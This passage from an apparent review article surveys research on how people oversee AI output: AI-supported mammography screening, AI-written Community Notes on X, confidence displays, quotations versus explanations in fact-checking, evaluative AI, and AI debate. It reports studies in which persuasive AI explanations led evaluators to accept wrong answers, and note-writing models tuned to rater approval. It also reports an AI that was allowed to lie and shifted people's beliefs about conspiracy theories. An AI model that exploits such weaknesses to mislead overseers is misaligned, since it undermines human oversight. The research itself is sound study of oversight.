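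ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but chance could explain that difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse, with up to 20% more interval cancers as the limit, and it only just met that test. The increase in cancers found at screening is much firmer evidence of a difference between the groups.

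It is less certain whether the extra detection helped the women. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening might have caught some of the others in time, and some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

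The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

The AI score is an imperfect guide to where a second reader is needed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a screening AI on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older one. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of these would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. The comparison also shows that a software update can change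 which cases get a second reader, even if the rule stays the same.

### Community Notes

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while leaving all the rating to people. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

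In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the AI writer they run for X. The writer starts with posts that users have questioned and predicts which could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the posts and draft notes, and further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. Once a note is up for rating, another program monitors the early ratings and can delete the note after as few as three.

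This saves raters a lot of effort. In June 2026 the writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. But the savings depend on AI deciding what raters see. According to Miller and colleagues' figures, the writer drafted about 240,000 notes that month and submitted about 40,000, of which X displayed about 3,600. Raters never saw the 200,000 or so drafts that weren't submitted. The models that write and filter the notes have also learned from past ratings, so they favour notes that raters are likely to approve, and raters may never see an accurate note that they would dislike.

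In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI had to wait until enough users had questioned a post, so its notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. The study measured how helpful raters found the notes but did not separately check their accuracy.

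Having AI write more notes can't help much if the notes don't get enough ratings. *Briefing* (DiResta and two journalists, 2026) reports that 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings. Raters may also disagree. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged. Officials and the Associated Press disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes won enough agreement to appear. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 US midterms, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026). That figure doesn't separate claims that nobody wrote a note about from claims where raters disagreed about the notes.

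DiResta also objects to X's role. In September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of the AI notes and 55% of all notes that raters found helpful. Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation out of the company's hands. Raters can reject anything X's accounts propose, but they can only approve notes that someone has submitted. The balance between drafting and rating is still changing. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

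### Putting confidence into words

The confidence score used to route cases can also appear on the evaluator's screen. Without it, people have to judge an AI's reliability from its prose, which can mislead them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared language models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence.

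Both gaps narrowed considerably when the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence in its answer. They found this by applying the matching rule to results they had already collected. This is good evidence that ordinary explanations leave out useful information, but it doesn't show that people would make better decisions with matched explanations.

Small differences in how an AI expresses confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". Designers can't assume that a mild hedge will reduce reliance only slightly. If an AI is right 60% of the time when it uses the first phrase, people who reject nearly all of those answers will miss many correct ones.

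Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which summarises that result, tested whether pointing to the doubtful part of an answer helps. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw an overall score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

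None of the displays improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, up from 67.4% without it), and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. People may have taken the unshaded words as reliable. But a word's probability depends partly on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. A model can give "opened" a low probability because "began operating" would fit just as well, and give a false date a high one.

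People who saw a score for each step searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores. They were no more accurate and no faster, so the display discouraged checking without any clear benefit. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites somewhat more favourable research on shading, in which word-level cues reduced over-reliance, but they often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

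### Why a calibrated score may not help

People may not take a percentage at face value, even though it avoids the ambiguity of words. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) used prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks and probabilities, to adjust an AI's calibrated scores before displaying them. People made better decisions with the adjusted scores. Nalisnick and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people also did better with scores that were too high or too low than with calibrated ones. Such adjustments may correct for how people read probabilities, but the displayed number no longer matches how often the AI is right. Inflated scores are particularly risky for oversight because they also make the AI's errors more persuasive.

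A rater who understands a confidence score may still gain nothing from it. Suppose an AI judge marks ten sentences "accurate" with 70% confidence, and seven of the ten ratings are right. The rater's trust is well calibrated if they expect about three errors, but they can't tell which three ratings are wrong because all ten have the same score. If the rater knows nothing else, their best policy is to accept all ten, as they would have done without the score. An earlier study summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

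The rater therefore has to know something the AI doesn't, a possibility that *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) raised in an early study of confidence displays. The rater's own confidence also has to combine sensibly with the AI's. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) showed mathematically that in some situations a rational person can't make the best decisions from calibrated scores, because of how those scores relate to the person's own confidence.

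Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was designed to be perfectly calibrated, which means its probabilities were correct on average across piles. For example, it might give 54% for two piles, one with 64% red cards and one with 44%. The best guess would be red for the first pile and black for the second, but only the cards the player had seen could help tell the piles apart.

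For one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards to hide this difference, so players tended to see too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. Their own confidence then misled them when they needed it to add information to the AI's score. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the other groups reached the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than this group, although the AI was equally well calibrated for everyone. Adjusting the AI's scores to account for players' own confidence helped the disadvantaged group by only about two percentage points.

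A confidence score adds even less information after routing. In the fact-checking study, every sentence sent to people had a confidence of 0.62 or lower, so a rater who knew the routing rule would already know that the AI's confidence was low. When the AI's verdict on these sentences was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and its confidence score did worse than raters who had no help.

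## Showing evidence, explanations or verdicts

An assistant that has checked a sentence can show the evaluator all or part of its work. Jain and colleagues tested how much to show in a second round of their fact-checking study, using the 280 sentences on which the AI judge had the lowest confidence. The assistant's verdicts on these sentences were less accurate than those of an ordinary rater working alone, so it could help only if some of the work behind the verdicts was better than the verdicts themselves.

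### Ten displays of the same work

The researchers split raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Another saw the assistant's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the assistant had picked as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations that included its reasoning, verdict or confidence score. The last group saw a short debate consisting of two complete fact-checks, one for the sentence's accuracy and one against it. Raters with an assistant read several warnings that it could be misleading, and every verdict was labelled as possibly wrong.

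Only the quotations, shown with the search results, clearly raised accuracy. The table compares them with no help and with a fuller display.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

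One caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which also fits the scores in the other two columns. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

Raters who saw the quotations did better than unaided raters when the assistant's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The fuller display helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, it lowered raters' accuracy to below chance. Adding the confidence score to this display didn't prevent that drop. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong. The drop with a verdict alone was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, so the study doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe.

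Search results without quotations made no detectable difference (68.7%), and neither did the debate (64.9%). Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both. That seems unlikely for the search results, because raters spent longer on each sentence with them than with any other display. They may have read a lot of text without finding the lines that mattered. Every kind of help slowed raters down, including the useful quotations.

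The evidence that fuller displays mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Chance would very rarely produce the harm from the fullest displays. But because nine displays were compared with no help, chance alone could produce a gain as convincing as the one for quotations up to one time in five. Quotations also did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays.

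Some additional groups could earn double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67% on sentences that the assistant got wrong, but the fuller display still misled raters who were offered the bonus. Among raters with a bonus, those who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Quotations may therefore help less when people are already making more effort.

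### The follow-up and the effect of practice

The second round collected too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers tested the quotation display again with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters in the first round. Routing to these raters gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, versus 89.3% for routing to unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

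However, the follow-up raters differed from the first-round raters in more than the display they saw. Anyone who had taken part earlier could return, so many may have had practice, and some may have seen the same sentences before. The follow-up also had no concurrent group of unaided raters for comparison.

A later round suggests that practice could explain much of the gain. In that round, unaided raters from the same pool were individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round and just below the 75.1% that individual raters with quotations had achieved in the follow-up. With routing, their majority vote brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, reproducing half of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. Another group in the same round used quotations and reached 90.5%, which was not a detectable improvement.

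This comparison is also imperfect. The later raters had probably had more practice than those in the follow-up, which would exaggerate the effect. But each sentence also received fewer ratings, which weakens a majority vote and would hide some of the effect. The 91.3% is good evidence that people with quotations can improve on this AI judge. The second round is a better guide to the effect of the quotations themselves, because its groups worked over the same period and shared no members.

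### Passages compared with explanations

Irons and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO compared passages with explanations as aids for checking answers extracted from science news. They randomly assigned 162 people to see the full article, three paragraphs or an AI explanation. Each person judged 15 answers about efforts to protect threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found.

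| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

On average 70% of the answers were correct, so a perfect evaluator would have accepted about 70%. The last two rows are calculations from the rows above them. If *a* is the share of correct answers that people accept and *b* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

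accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3b

Accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 − 0.6*b*, where *b* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. For the explanation group this is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so people who read explanations accepted about six in ten of the wrong answers.

The difference in overall accuracy between the groups could have been due to chance. The people who read explanations missed many errors, but they made up for it by accepting nearly every correct answer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 95% and the paragraph group about 84%. But anyone who accepted every answer without reading anything would also have scored 95%. An organisation that employs people to find errors would do better with the paragraphs, despite the lower score.

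The explanations were more one-sided than a normal assistant's because the model was asked to justify even the wrong answers, though it sometimes explained why they were wrong instead. But participants had reason to expect a real check, because the researchers told them that another AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The experiment shows how people respond to a persuasive case for a wrong answer, but a model asked only to check the answers might have caught many of the errors.

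The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Trust averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale among people who saw explanations, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article and 4.3 for those with the paragraphs. Trust in the supporting material was about the same in all three groups.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a model that did try to check the claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave the ChatGPT of the time ten passages from Wikipedia and asked it whether each of 200 claims was true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool people, and ChatGPT was right on 78% of them. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five groups, then judged 20 claims each. The table splits their accuracy by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right, even for groups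 that never saw that explanation.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 with explanations. Correct explanations helped people judge claims quickly, but people did worse with incorrect explanations than with no help.

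Showing ChatGPT's arguments for both answers removed most of the harm from its errors. It also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, since readers had to work out which argument to believe. They most often said they chose the more convincing one. Readers who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than those who saw only the passages. With only 16 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

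Current models are much stronger than the 2023 version of ChatGPT and would give fewer wrong explanations of claims like these. The result still matters for the remaining errors, because it gives no reason to think people would catch a larger share of them.

### Why explanations persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) identifies a weakness in the evidence that explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes, as developers have often hoped they would. In the earlier experiments the paper reviews, explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood its reasoning.

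Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the recommendation, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

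Adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighting reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall difference was small. Highlighting chosen by a researcher did no better than the AI's.

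The book reviews were an exception, in that explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, which may have taught them to be more careful with the AI's advice.

That exception fits a simple account of when explanations help. A reader can find an error in an explanation only by comparing it with something else, such as their own knowledge, a source or another part of the explanation. To a reader who has none of these, a wrong explanation can look as good as a right one. Si and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third for career wins among baseball managers, when he ranked fifth. When they asked ChatGPT to argue that the claim was true, it repeated that he ranked third and said Wikipedia supported this. A reader who didn't know the ranking had no way to tell from this explanation that the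 claim was false.

In that experiment, people who overruled wrong explanations most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation rejected a claim about where a judge had died and been buried, then gave details that confirmed it. Participants who also had the passages relied mainly on them instead.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an AI's answer, and made half the answers wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

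| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People also agreed less often with a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, so people can't count on finding one.

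An evaluator can compare a claim with a quotation from an independent source. If the assistant misreads the right page, its explanation will repeat the mistake, but the evaluator can still notice the correct information in the quotation, such as the word "suspension" in the Golden Gate Bridge example.

This may be why quotations worked well on the low-confidence sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not check whether the quotations were sound for the sentences the assistant got wrong.

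### When evidence falls short

Evidence can help directly only if people read it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The links still reduced agreement with wrong answers, but a designer can't assume that people who see a link will check it.

People read more of the evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents in the same window as each claim, where participants could open them with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among those who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict and 55% to 57% among those who saw one, so explanations still reduced checking.

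However, the explanations did not make people significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. They did so 39.5% of the time with a standard explanation and 35.5% without one. This is more encouraging than the results of Si and colleagues, whose participants did badly on ChatGPT's errors even with the passages beside its explanation. Two documents may be easier to check than ten passages. The tasks also differed, since participants in the newer study could say that more research was needed instead of using the AI's verdict. This let them reject a doubtful verdict without working out the right answer.

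Even careful readers can't use evidence that the assistant didn't find. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. ChatGPT's explanations were based on the same passages, so they were also less accurate on those claims, at 67.6% compared with 80.4% when the passages were complete. A fluent explanation gives readers little sign that evidence is missing.

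Answers that draw on several parts of a long text are especially hard to check from extracts. Irons and colleagues compared people who had the full article, three paragraphs or explanations. They found no clear differences in accuracy between the groups on short facts, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. People with paragraphs tended to reject lists and summaries too often, perhaps because they couldn't confirm every item.

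The keyword search may have added to the problem, because it was poorly suited to finding what an answer had left out. If an answer lists two of the three threats to a bird, a search for those two may not find the third. For incomplete answers, Irons and colleagues suggest sending people to the full text.

An assistant can also select evidence that favours one side. In Jain and colleagues' system, a program checked that every quotation matched the search results word for word, which prevents invented quotations but not one-sided ones. The quotations that raters saw came from a run of the model that had reached the assistant's final verdict, so they could have favoured that verdict even when it was not on screen.

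Raters with quotations were no less accurate when the verdict was wrong, possibly because the researchers had trained the model to look for evidence both for and against a claim. Raters could also look through the other search results. A model that had learned to win raters' approval might instead pick true quotations that all supported the same verdict, and this experiment doesn't show whether raters would notice.

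There are reasons to doubt that they would. Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their documents, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. The researchers therefore advise caution about how people may interpret statistical evidence. Naming the source would at least give people a better clue to a document's reliability.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. The study tested conversations, so it doesn't measure the effect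 of selective quotation. But people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than did those who heard the case against it, so evaluators' impressions may be a poor guide to whether an assistant is misleading them.

### How people combine the tools

Most of these experiments gave each person a fixed display. Outside an experiment, an evaluator can often read the AI's verdict, ask it questions and inspect the evidence in any order. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have this choice. FYI is a browser extension that opens beside an article and helps readers check its claims against a dataset. Its automatic check gives a verdict with reasoning and a chart. Readers can also chat with an AI, look through the data in a table or build their own charts.

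The researchers used FYI as a design probe, a prototype meant to reveal how people work. They recruited 24 people through universities and research groups but lost two participants' data. Most of the remaining 22 were comfortable with charts and AI. Participants checked an article about the film industry against data on 1,724 films, thinking aloud as they worked.

Every participant used at least three of the four tools. Nine tended to start with the AI and confirm its answer by hand, six tended to start by hand and use the AI as a supplement, and four tended to do both at the same time. These habits were flexible. One participant relied on the AI at first but switched mainly to charts after the automatic check gave a wrong verdict. Another started by hand and gradually let the automatic check run in the background.

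Participants most often used charts to check the AI's work. They opened the chart builder 55 times after the automatic check had finished. Ten of the 22 considered a claim settled once they had made a clear chart themselves. Another common approach was to keep checking until several tools gave the same result. But building a chart takes skill, and people who found it too demanding had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

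The researchers had written six of the article's claims and knew the right verdict for each. For these claims, they could compare 79 of the participants' verdicts with those of the automatic check, which used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

| Type of claim | Verdicts | Automatic check right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
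| All | 79 | 56 | 60 |

Participants gave only four more correct verdicts than the automatic check, despite the extra work. The study had no group without AI help and no group that had to accept the AI's verdicts, so it can't show how much any of the tools contributed. Participants' confidence averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all their verdicts.

Most of the mistakes on misleading claims involved one sentence, which correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating but then concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. A chart of ratings by genre would confirm the first part and could easily make the whole sentence look true. To reject it, participants had to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the data, and none of FYI's tools was designed to point that out.

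## Presenting the case for and against

The FYI users who accepted the sentence about dramas had found evidence for part of it, but the tool never prompted them to look for reasons to reject it. Some designs are meant to supply those reasons. An assistant can list the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, or two AI systems can argue for opposing answers while a person judges between them.

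### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what the other person is thinking of doing, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative they suggest. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

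Miller argues that most AI decision aids, like Bluster, recommend an answer and then justify it. A person who disagrees gets little further help. Even a contrastive explanation, which gives the reasons for recommending A over B, doesn't include the case for B. People may also fixate on the recommended answer and look only for evidence that supports it.

In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person picks a hypothesis (a possible answer) and the tool supplies evidence for and against it. His mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven diagnoses as plausible. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative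 AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin images but does not test it with users.

The design follows research on how experts make decisions. They tend to narrow the options quickly by intuition and then look for evidence about each remaining one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on one idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The most successful trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

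Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. This fits a doctor or an examiner better than a paid rater with a couple of minutes for each sentence. Miller accepts that AI recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale.

### Weight of evidence

A tool of this kind needs a way to work out whether a fact counts for or against a hypothesis, and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is

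log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

where P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a hotel review is fake. The review gives no details of the room, and the account that posted it has a long history. The weights below are in natural logarithms and based on invented figures.

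| Evidence | Share of fake reviews | Share of genuine reviews | Weight for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details of the room | 60% | 20% | log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 |
| Account with a long history | 10% | 50% | log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 |
| Both together | | | −0.51 |

The missing details suggest a fake, but the account's history is stronger evidence that the review is genuine. Together, they multiply the odds that the review is fake by 0.6, whose natural logarithm is −0.51. If half of all reviews on the site are fake, the odds fall from 1 to 0.6 and the probability from 50% to 37.5%. If 80% are fake, the odds fall from 4 to 2.4, and the review is still about 71% likely to be fake. An evaluator can use the weights to judge how far to change their mind, but also needs to know how common fakes are to reach a conclusion. They could easily forget this if they see only the weights.

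Adding the weights is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent within fake reviews and within genuine ones. If the tool listed "no details of the room" and "no details of the bathroom" separately, it would count nearly the same fact twice. Le and colleagues also point out that a person may reasonably give some evidence less weight than the model does. For example, a doctor should ignore dense hair in a skin image, even if the model strongly associates it with a diagnosis.

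### Tests of evaluative AI

To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw those weights but not the prediction. The third group, called the evaluative group, saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

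Participants stated how likely they thought each price was. The researchers scored these estimates with a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap across questions between a person's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. The reliance figures below show how often people's answers matched the AI's wrong predictions or differed from its right ones, even in the groups that never saw a prediction.

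| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group had the best Brier score and took no longer than the others. Compared with the group that saw predictions, its over-reliance was about 21 percentage points lower and its under-reliance about 7 points higher. That was a good trade-off because the AI was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in fewer than about 24% of cases, showing its predictions would produce more correct answers than the evaluative approach, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price.

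The absolute scores were poor. Someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any group. The study also had no group without AI help, so it can't show whether the evidence improved on people's own judgement.

In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price (the evaluative group) used it more than the other groups did, but it could also mislead them. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, so everyone in the evaluative group chose medium, but the price was high. Hiding the AI's prediction gives little protection when the evidence on screen points to the same answer. Unlike a quotation from an independent source, the evidence weights came from the same model as the prediction.

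Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did include people without AI help, and the results were less encouraging. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative group clicked one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. This did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence.

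The two experiments differed in several ways, including the task and the number of facts, but the difference that matters for design is that participants in the house-price study had some evidence on screen from the start, whereas Kornowicz's had to ask for it. Miller wants people to control what they look at, but that control also lets them skip evidence that might change their minds. He acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

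### What clinicians wanted

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is an 18-month study of a team in Norway that was developing an AI to estimate infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. The study covered nine infants and three clinicians. The developers expected the clinicians to want an explanation of the model's inner workings, but when asked what they needed, the clinicians couldn't say.

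The clinicians' needs became clearer once they saw real predictions. The AI gave the second infant a 1% risk, but a specialist was slightly worried and planned another examination. She asked to see what in the video had led to the model's prediction. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by repeatedly replaying a ten-second clip. The developers therefore built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts the AI had rated as risky and judge for themselves.

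For the eighth infant, the AI predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians had judged the risk low. The specialist first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

The graph was not evaluative AI in Miller's full sense, since it did not set out a case for each diagnosis and the clinicians saw the AI's prediction. It did let them test the prediction against their own expertise. The team could show clinicians a prediction only after they had decided on the infant's treatment, so they already had a view to compare it with. The study is good evidence of what these clinicians found useful, but it did not measure whether the graph made their assessments more accurate.

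### Debate between two AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a form of amplified oversight. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one clear contradiction. If honest debaters therefore tend to win, training AI systems to win debates could make them more truthful.

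The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and a question with two possible answers. Quotations from the story improved their accuracy, but adding a human-written argument for each answer did not improve it further.

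Those arguments did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments. They also gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

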